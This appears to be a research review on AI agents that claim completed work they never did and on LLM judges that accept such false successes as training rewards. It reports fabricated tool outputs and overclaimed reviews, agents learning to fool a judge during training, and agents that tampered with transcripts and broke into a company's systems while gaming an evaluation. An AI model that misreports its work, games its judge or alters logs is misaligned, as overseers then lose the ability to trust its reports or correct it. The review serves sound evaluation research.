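| GPT-4o-mini | 40.0% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.5% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.0% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 42.5% | 48.5% |

The rule misses about a third of the cases the judge flags, so its rates are lower bounds. All 13 models came out in 2025 or earlier, and several are much older than current models.

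The altered arguments can't explain the fabrications, because a run without a tool call has no arguments to alter. By a separate measure based on the execution logs, Gemini-2.0-Flash fabricated in 51% of runs both with and without the interference.

### An answer before the action

In Gurram's harness, the model calls a tool by writing a line that begins "Action:" and finishes by writing one that begins "Final Answer:". Nothing makes the model stop after writing an action. If it writes both lines in one reply, the harness accepts the final answer and ends the attempt without running the action. An agent can therefore write a correct request for London's weather and, in the same reply, give a made-up temperature as its final answer.

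The nine proprietary models made no tool call in 469 runs, and in 462 of these they wrote an action and a final answer together. The judge counted fabricated answers in 272 of the 469 runs.

The failure comes from both the model, which makes up the temperature, and the harness, which prevents the real one from arriving. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness but in 93.5% with native function calling, where the model submits each call in a separate structured format. Gurram also suggests cutting off the model's text after an action, or rejecting any final answer that follows an action that hasn't run. Developers would benefit from making such fixes before training, so that the agent can't earn a reward this way.

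Simulated tools don't seem to be the cause. In a small pilot, four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, including a web search engine and a Python interpreter. They gave a confident answer without a successful tool call in 13.8% of simulated runs and 11.6% of real ones. The 2.2-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 5.6 points lower with real tools to 1.2 points higher). GPT-4.1 was an exception, as its rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools. The pilot used different tasks from the main experiment, and its measure may also count agents that answered from memory.

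### Three kinds of false report

A run without any tool call is an extreme case. More often, an agent does some of the work and misreports a particular step. The restaurant agent could do this in three ways:

| False report | Example | Record that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| An action that the agent never made | It says it pressed "Reserve" but made no click | The log of executed actions |
| An effect that the action didn't have | It clicks beside the button and says the table is reserved | The page or booking record after the click |
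| Output that the tool didn't return | It gives the user an invented booking number | The text that the website returned |

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses similar categories. It tests nine models on 224 tasks in copies of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Its labelling rules define an "action hallucination" as a claim to have done something that doesn't appear in the record of the run. An "outcome hallucination" is a false claim of completion despite evidence to the contrary. A "context hallucination" is a reference to information that appears nowhere in the task, the record or the tools' responses.

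In one run, an agent planned to delete an old calendar, never did so, and then reported that every task was complete. In another, an agent opened a Slack conversation, received its identifier, and two steps later used an invented identifier instead.

A single report can combine several of these errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a "hub" in the file-storage service Box and add eight files to it. It never sent a request to create the hub. Instead it tried to add files to a different kind of collection, received an empty response, then checked and found that only a collection called "Favorites" existed. In its summary, it claimed it had created the hub, added the eight files and verified the result.

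Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a simpler example in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, where an agent reports clicking a button although the screen shows that the click missed. They use the example to explain their design and don't count how often such misreports occur.

Pysklo and colleagues don't report separate rates for the three kinds. A language model found some kind of hallucination in 36.8% of 3,955 runs, with rates ranging from 12.3% for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 61.7% for Llama 4 Scout. The hallucination category also includes other errors, such as assuming a tool can do something it can't. Giving agents the relevant documentation cut the overall rate by 21.2 percentage points, so some of these errors probably arise when an agent lacks the information it needs to do what the user asked.

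*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) isolates invented output by making tools fail. The rate at which agents reported values their tools hadn't returned was 10.17% with a neutral prompt and 14.10% with a prompt typical of deployed products. These rates were highest, at 30.2% and 45.3%, when a tool reported success but withheld the value for lack of permission. Among prompts from existing agent frameworks, the one that insisted most firmly on a final answer produced the most fabrication. An instruction to verify reduced fabrication in all three additional models, and the reduction was significant in two. A reward that always favors giving an answer might have a similar effect to the insistent prompt, but this experiment didn't involve training.

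### Newer models

Newer models seem less likely to invent a tool they don't have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of prompts that called for a missing capability, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote both a fake tool call and a fake result.

Agents still claim work they haven't done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. A program checked which files' contents had reached the model. It counted a file if the model had received even one line unique to it, so models weren't marked as overclaiming for files they had only skimmed.

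In 409 of 1,140 runs (35.9%), the agent explicitly claimed a complete review although it had left at least one file unopened. These were 52.8% of the runs with unopened files. Claude Fable 5 made this false claim in 39% of all its runs, Claude Opus 5 in 36% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34%. Grok-4.6 did so in only 8%, but in another 54% it left files unopened without mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

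These rates aren't comparable with Gurram's, because most of these agents did a good deal of real work. The researchers also chose large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as for GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These flags also cover behavior other than false reports, so the rate of false reports may not have halved.

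### Whether training causes false reports

None of these rates shows the effect of training, because the studies didn't compare the finished models with earlier stages. The closest evidence is OpenAI's own account, reported by Smyth and colleagues, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its actions to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. That would be gaming, but the explanation was given after the fact and didn't come from an experiment.

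OpenAI says it reduced the problem by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for reporting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still reported a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. Reviewing many files differs from attempting an impossible task, so this result doesn't prove that the training failed.

Smyth and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't involve gaming. If the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, training never distinguished doing the work from claiming it. The model would claim work it hadn't done only later, on tasks where the work is tedious.

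Whatever the cause, training against a flawed scorer would easily lead models that already make false reports to make more of them. A policy that invents results in 40% of its attempts would encounter the scorer's error almost immediately.

Invented results can also score higher than honest attempts. In Gurram's experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote at least one call with invalid parameters in 79 of 175 runs, or about 45%. Suppose honest calls fail at that rate and the agent truthfully reports each failure. A scorer that reads only the agent's account and gives 1 point for each reported success would give an honest step 0.55 points on average and an invented success 1 point.

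### Scoring from the execution log

A scorer that reads the execution log would give the invented success nothing. Gurram's validator shows what such a scorer has to check. It is a program that marks a run as correct only if

tools × parameters × state × answer = 1

where each factor is 1 if the run passes that check and 0 if it fails. The agent must have made the required calls with the right parameters. Any records it was supposed to change must be in the right state, and the values in its answer must match what the correct calls returned. Gurram applies these checks to whole runs, but developers could apply most of them to individual steps.

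The check on parameters matters because a call can run normally and still answer the wrong question. When Gurram's harness changed an argument and the call ran without errors, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents rarely noticed the changed argument and corrected the call. A scorer that checked only whether a call had run, and whether the answer matched the call's output, would approve an answer that gave the weather in Manchester to a user who asked about London.

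People can miss false reports too if they don't see the log. Three annotators labelled runs using only descriptions of the tasks, and their majority verdict differed from the validator's on 18 of 85 runs. The recomputed tool outputs supported the validator's verdict in 16 of these runs and the annotators' verdict in none. In eight of the 18, the agent described a plausible result without running any tool.

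Programs that check logs can also be wrong. Gurram found that the stored reference solution contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks. Using those solutions would have lowered measured accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%, and an agent trained on them would have lost reward for correct work. A simple rule for detecting invented numbers also did badly. It stopped 62 attempts by GPT-4o-mini, but without the rule the model got only 24% of those tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks. The rule had flagged list numbers and parts of dates as invented values.

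Pysklo and colleagues score only the resulting state. They compare each service's database before and after the run, give credit for each required change, and fail the run if anything else changed. The agent's claims can't raise or lower this score, so the agent that falsely reported deleting the old calendar still scored 87.5% for the rest of its work. To discourage false reports, a developer would have to compare them with the log and penalize any discrepancy.

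The agent also must not be able to alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite a review by METR, which evaluates AI models, of an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with those transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

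### Two judges that don't read the agent's account

A desktop or live website may not provide a complete log of what each click did. Suh and colleagues use two judges that rely on other evidence. Their system turns an agent's recorded attempt at a computer task into a reusable program, runs it, and revises it when a judge finds a failure. The verdicts guide these revisions and aren't used as training rewards, but a similar judge could produce step rewards.

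The step judge works in two stages. First, one model compares the screenshots from before and after each step and describes what changed. It isn't given the task, the code or the purpose of the step, because a model told that a step was meant to save a file may describe the file as saved even when the screenshots don't show it. Another model then uses the task, the code and all the descriptions to identify the first step that went wrong.

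The task-completion judge inspects the machine after the run. It can read files, query databases and take screenshots, but it can't change anything. This lets it catch failures that look fine on screen, such as a spreadsheet that shows the right formula but was never saved.

A human annotator checked 19 runs that the task-completion judge had rejected and agreed with 16 of the rejections. This sample contains no runs that the judge accepted, so it can't show how often the judge accepts failures, which is the error that an agent could exploit. On the 16 real failures, the step judge's accuracy depended on whether the problem was visible:

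| Where the failure occurred | Step judge named the right step or one close to it |
|---|---|
| Visible on screen | 9 of 10 |
| Hidden inside a script | 0 of 6 |

The judge was meant to read what each script returns, but it didn't receive this output. If it produced step rewards without the output, an agent could learn to do its work in scripts, where the judge can't see the errors.

Suh and colleagues say they ablate the two judges, but they report only how often the judges agree with the benchmark and the annotator. They have no run without the step judge, so its contribution is unknown.

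The judges are also strict. A program had to pass every judged run, up to five in a row, and they approved only 11.4% to 40.1% of the programs that later proved reliable. They rejected 69.3% to 94.4% of the unreliable ones. In the weakest case, desktop tasks with programs built by Claude Opus 5, they approved 35.3% of reliable programs and 30.7% of unreliable ones, so approval was little evidence that a program worked. When the verdicts guide revisions, strictness mainly adds time. If they were used as a reward, an agent that did the task properly would often get nothing and learn little from it.

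## Confident claims of completion and the judges that believe them

The judges that Suh and colleagues used to check their programs were too strict. Most judges have the opposite fault and accept failed runs, especially ones that read like successes. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-use agents, and every model's most common error was accepting an incomplete task. The best judge caught 88.9% of the failed runs, but a weak agent fails so often that even this judge would give about a third of its rewards to failures. Researchers have proposed at least three remedies and tested two of them by training an agent.

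### 1,019 runs and 27 judges

*OSReward* tests verdicts on whole runs, not on single steps. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models did tasks on the web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, in up to 100 steps. Three people independently labelled each run after reviewing all its screenshots, reasoning and actions. They disagreed on a quarter of the runs, and two senior reviewers decided those together. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures. A correct answer counts as a failure if the agent guessed or remembered it instead of finding or checking it on the screen.

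Each judge received the task, the last five screenshots, and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions at every step. The prompt warned that the agent might falsely claim success in this text. These are the results for some of the judges, in percent. The hard set is a selection of 284 runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed about, and 70% of the 284 are failures.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Accuracy, hard set | Failures caught, hard set |
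|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8 | 95.7 | 81.8 | 59.5 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 80.9 | 87.2 | 59.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 96.8 | 69.0 | 39.4 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 99.8 | 46.3 | 31.1 | 1.5 |

In two-thirds of all errors, and at least 48% of each judge's errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task. A few judges, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, were fairly strict, but overall the judges wrongly accepted three runs for every one they wrongly rejected. One task required the agent to run "git status". The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's account made the task sound complete, and judges accepted the run.

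On the hard set, the best judge fell from 89.7% to 69.7%, about what a judge would score by rejecting every run. The researchers chose these runs for their difficulty, so the rates aren't typical. They may be a better guide to what happens in training, though, because an agent that games its judge will produce more and more failures that look like successes.

Longer runs were also harder to judge. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, eight judges together wrongly accepted 20% of shorter failed runs and 37% of those with more than 16 steps. Sun and colleagues think this is because five screenshots aren't enough to confirm that a long task is complete. If they're right, an agent that prolongs its attempts might also get a more lenient final verdict.

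Using several judges doesn't help much. A majority vote among the top three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the judges tend to be wrong about the same runs.

### Why the bias matters for step rewards

Developers use the same models to score steps, as Duan and colleagues did with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their terminal judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted 13.8% of the failed runs in *OSReward*. That is above the 8% false-acceptance rate at which a stuck phone agent starts to gain from falsely declaring its task complete.

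A judge that accepts "I have completed the form" at the end of a run may well accept it in the middle. *OSReward* can't confirm this, but *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. The researchers had people label 5,634 steps from 278 computer-use runs, and about 500 of the steps were errors. Six combinations of judging method and model caught between 12.6% and 43.0% of these errors. The researchers picked runs whose outcome was hard to see, so judges may do better on ordinary steps.

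When a judge scores a failed run as a success, basic GRPO reinforces every action in the run, including the mistake that caused the failure.

### What the verdicts depend on

Sun and colleagues removed parts of the input to see which ones the judges used. Changing the screenshots made little difference. With the last three instead of the last five, or with the first one and the last two, accuracy moved by less than half a point. Removing text had a larger effect:

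| Text removed | Loss of accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Reasoning and actions | 7.2 points | 22.7% |

For comparison, asking the same judge again with some randomness in its output changed 6% to 9% of verdicts.

Each changed verdict went either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so one can work out from these numbers how many went each way. With the reasoning hidden, the two shares add up to 11.6% and differ by 1.8 percentage points, so 6.7% of verdicts became wrong and 4.9% became right. With the actions hidden as well, about 15% became wrong and about 8% became right.

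Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen, which is why a confident claim can fool them. The tests support the first point better than the second. A judge that sees only the last five screenshots needs the text to know what happened earlier. This matters most on the web, where removing all the text reduced accuracy by several times the average amount. The researchers also report these changes as overall accuracy, so we can't tell whether the corrected verdicts were mainly false successes.

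### Hiding the agent's account

Letting a judge read the agent's account can lead it to accept false claims, though withholding the account may remove useful information. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's reasoning text alone can sway judges, and that warning them about this reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Hiding the reasoning during training would probably lose a judge less than 1.8 points. Nobody had trained the agents in *OSReward* to please these judges, so their reasoning often described honestly what they were doing. Once training rewards convincing descriptions, the reasoning becomes less informative, and a judge loses less by not seeing it. Nobody has measured when hiding it becomes the better choice.

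Even if the judge sees an agent's actions but not its reasoning, the actions can contain part of the agent's account. On Ubuntu, the agents in *OSReward* describe in words the button or field they want to click. An agent could describe the right button but click the wrong one, and a mismatch of this kind misled WebArbiter in one test. A developer can avoid this by recording what the click hit.

Hiding text doesn't give the judge the evidence it lacks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that handle customer requests, such as changing a flight or returning an order, in the benchmark tau2-bench. In 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, the agent's last message claimed it had done something it hadn't. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result, the share was 3%. Advani cautions that the telecom tasks differ in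 other ways too.

Advani then asked five models to tell these false claims from real successes. Each score below is the probability that a judge rates a random false claim as more suspicious than a random success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the judge received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 0.576 | 0.488 |
| The run without the agent's last message | 0.640 | 0.521 |
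| Only the user's requests and the tools' output | 0.605 | 0.545 |
| The run and the benchmark's specification of the task | 0.632 | 0.529 |

Hiding the account helped these two judges a little, but they did only slightly better than guessing. Each score comes from about 200 runs, so some of the small differences could be chance. A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored much higher, at about 0.83 on new tasks. But it would make a poor reward, because an agent could learn to phrase its claims differently. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, both the classifier and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

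### How many rewards go to failed runs

A judge's error rates don't directly tell a developer how many of the rewards are wrong, because that also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Let p be the agent's success rate, s the share of successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it catches. Among the runs that earn a reward, the share of false successes is

(1 − p)(1 − f) ÷ [ps + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

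Take 100 runs by an agent that succeeds 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, with its rates on the full set, would accept about 18 of the 20 successes and 9 of the 80 failures. So 9 of the 27 rewarded runs, or 33%, would be false successes. GPT-4o would accept about 19 successes and 25 failures, and more than half of its rewards would go to failed runs. Here are the shares for this agent and for one that succeeds 60% of the time:

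| Judge | Agent succeeds 20% of the time | Agent succeeds 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 18% |

The problem is therefore worst at the start of training and on hard tasks. If the 20% agent's runs were as hard to judge as those in the hard set, 63% of the rewards from Claude Opus 4.8 would go to failed runs.

Training can still work with this many wrong rewards. The average reward is s for a success and 1 − f for a failure, a difference of s + f − 1. That difference is 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.66 for GPT-4o. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified model that as long as this difference is above zero, the policy keeps improving and random errors mainly slow it down.

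The danger comes from errors that the agent can cause. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward checks and found the same pattern for random errors. But when a policy could learn to trigger wrong acceptances, training stalled or collapsed, sometimes even when these were rare at first.

A weak agent doesn't need a very lenient judge for this to happen. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the 20% agent earns an average of

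0.2 × 0.911 + 0.8 × 0.111 = 0.27

per run. GRPO reinforces whatever earns more than the average of the group. A type of false claim that the judge accepts 30% of the time, as it did with failures in the hard set, would therefore get a positive advantage on average. For the 60% agent, the average is 0.59, and training would discourage the same claim.

The problem is worse on tasks that the agent never completes. If all eight attempts at a task fail and the judge's errors are independent, Claude Opus 4.8 accepts at least one attempt 61% of the time and GPT-4o does so 95% of the time. If the judge accepts exactly one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.6, the same as a lone real success would.

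### A judge that became lenient during training

Wan and colleagues observed this kind of gaming when they trained Qwen3-VL-8B on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. Both the judge that supplied the reward and the benchmark's rule-based checks graded each training run. The table shows how the pass rates changed over 75 updates, in percentage points, for three judges. A positive gap means the judge passed more runs than the rules did.

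| Judge | Change in judge's pass rate | Change in rule-based pass rate | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |

Most of the improvement reported by CUAJudge, an earlier method that reads many screenshots at once, wasn't real according to the rules. Before training, it passed fewer runs than the rules did, so a developer who tested it only then would have thought it strict. By the end, the agent had learned to produce failures that CUAJudge accepted.

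The rules can also be wrong. On another benchmark, a person reviewed 71 runs where a judge and the rules disagreed. Without knowing which verdict came from which, the reviewer agreed with the judge on 48. But rule errors could explain the CUAJudge result only if they became much more common during training with this judge and not with others. The researchers don't describe what the agent learned to do. It may have made more confident claims or left the screen looking finished.

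### OS-Shepherd: training a judge on false successes

Sun and colleagues trained their own judges, called OS-Shepherd, to catch more failures. The smaller one is based on Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. It first learned to imitate written verdicts on about 70,000 runs that several strong judges had agreed on almost unanimously. Then came a short round of reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, most of them false successes that the model had misjudged on its first try but judged correctly on another. These are the results, in percent:

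| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Failures caught, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9 | 59.9 | 14.1 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6 | 86.0 | 57.6 |

For the agent that succeeds 20% of the time, the share of rewards that go to failures would fall from 62% to 39%, but the judge would reject about one real success in seven. The reinforcement learning hardly changed the judge's accuracy. It mainly made the judge stricter, so it caught more failures and accepted fewer successes.

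The low price matters because training needs many verdicts. *OpenWebRL* used about 43,200 verdicts from GPT-4.1 in a typical run. Sun and colleagues estimate that 51,200 verdicts would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

If every judge mistakes a failed run for a success, the run enters OS-Shepherd's training data labelled as a success. OS-Shepherd could therefore learn to accept the failures that are hardest to detect.

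Sun and colleagues tested OS-Shepherd only on recorded runs. They didn't train an agent against it, so we don't know whether an agent would find new ways to fool it, as one did with CUAJudge.

### Judging only the final screen

In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026), the judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, uses only the instruction and the final screenshot to decide whether the task is complete. It doesn't receive the agent's reasoning or list of actions, so a false claim there can't affect the verdict. But an agent could still end on a screen that looks right, such as a booking form it has filled in but not submitted.

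They also correct the reward for the judge's known errors. Let a be the share of failures that the judge accepts and b the share of successes that it rejects, both estimated from labelled runs on separate tasks. The verdict is 1 or 0, and the agent earns

(verdict − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

With GPT-4o's rates from *OSReward*, a is 0.31 and b is 0.032. An accepted run then gets a reward of 1.05 and a rejected run gets −0.47. The average reward is 0 for failed runs and 1 for successful ones, as it would be with a perfect judge.

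Sumyk and Kosovan tested this by training UI-TARS, a computer-use agent, with PPO. These are the success rates, in percent, with a separate agent for each operating system:

| Reward | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| Judge's verdict | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Corrected verdict | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

The corrected reward beat the plain verdict by 5.1 points on average, but by only 1.6 points when one agent learned all three systems.

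The correction's benefit is hard to explain. It raises or lowers the reward for every accepted run by the same amount, so a false success still gets the same reward as a real one. GRPO would cancel the correction completely when rescaling the rewards. PPO's critic would also learn to predict the shift, and Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such rescaling doesn't change the expected direction of training. The larger rewards may have suited their training settings better, or the gains may be partly chance, since they report only one success rate for each set-up.

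The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. If the agent learned to fool the judge, and the share of failed runs that the judge accepts rose from 0.31 to 0.60, a failed run would receive an average reward of 0.44 instead of 0. A developer would have to keep labelling new runs to notice the change.

These experiments show that an agent can learn from a judge that sees only the final screen. No agent trained with a similar judge that could also read the agent's own account of its work, so it's unclear whether hiding that account helped.

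### SeekJudge: searching the run for evidence

SeekJudge searches the whole run for evidence instead of relying on the last few screenshots. It uses one 9-billion-parameter model in four roles. The first role compares the screenshots before and after each step and describes what changed, and the second identifies what each click hit. Their outputs form a text timeline that doesn't depend on the agent's own reasoning. The third role uses the timeline to generate questions about particular screenshots, for up to eight rounds, and the fourth answers each question from a single screenshot.

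Wan and colleagues designed it this way because a judge can overlook the decisive screenshot among many. They tested CUAJudge on 123 runs where one screenshot was enough to decide whether the agent had succeeded, and always included that screenshot. As they added more screenshots from the same run, the judge accepted more failures, and the share of accepted runs that were real successes fell from 56% to 45%. Sun and colleagues had found that the number of screenshots hardly affected overall accuracy, but accuracy can stay steady even when a judge accepts more runs.

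SeekJudge scores the whole run and also puts each step into one of nine classes. A step that completes a subgoal scores +0.15, an ordinary useful step 0, and a wrong action or a false claim of completion −0.15. The reward for the run is

run score + 2 × average step score

Averaging the step scores keeps them from adding up over a long run, but it also makes the penalty for a false claim small. In a 10-step run the penalty is 2 × 0.15 ÷ 10 = 0.03, and an agent could halve it by adding ten ordinary steps, so most of the protection must come from the run score.

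The researchers trained two agents with each kind of reward and tested them on new OSWorld tasks. These are the average success rates according to the benchmark's rules, in percent:

| Reward during training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's rules | 22.9 | 30.2 |
| CUAJudge | 24.5 | 25.1 |
| OS-Themis | 22.5 | 25.6 |
| SeekJudge | 28.0 | 31.6 |

Agents trained with SeekJudge scored 3.3 points higher on average than agents trained with the rules (standard error 1.15), even though the rules also determined the test scores. Each group had only 12 to 24 training tasks, so the agents trained with the rules may have overfit to those tasks.

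SeekJudge relied partly on rules, because the researchers used about 1,000 runs labelled by the benchmark's rules to turn its detailed scores into a run score. On the Impress tasks, they repeated the training of UI-TARS with a version of SeekJudge that hadn't used those runs. The success rate was 36.5%, compared with 38.8% when training with the usual version and 30.4% when training with the rules.

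SeekJudge was also less strict than OS-Shepherd-9B on the 278 labelled recorded runs. 31% of the runs SeekJudge accepted were failures, compared with 26% for OS-Shepherd-9B. But SeekJudge accepted more of the real successes, 81% against 63%.

In the main experiments, every step in a run received the same advantage. Wan and colleagues also tried adding each step's own score to its reward. Across the six combinations of agent and task group, the change in success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points. On average, success fell by 3.4 points for UI-TARS and hardly changed for Qwen3-VL-8B, so they kept rewarding the run as a whole.
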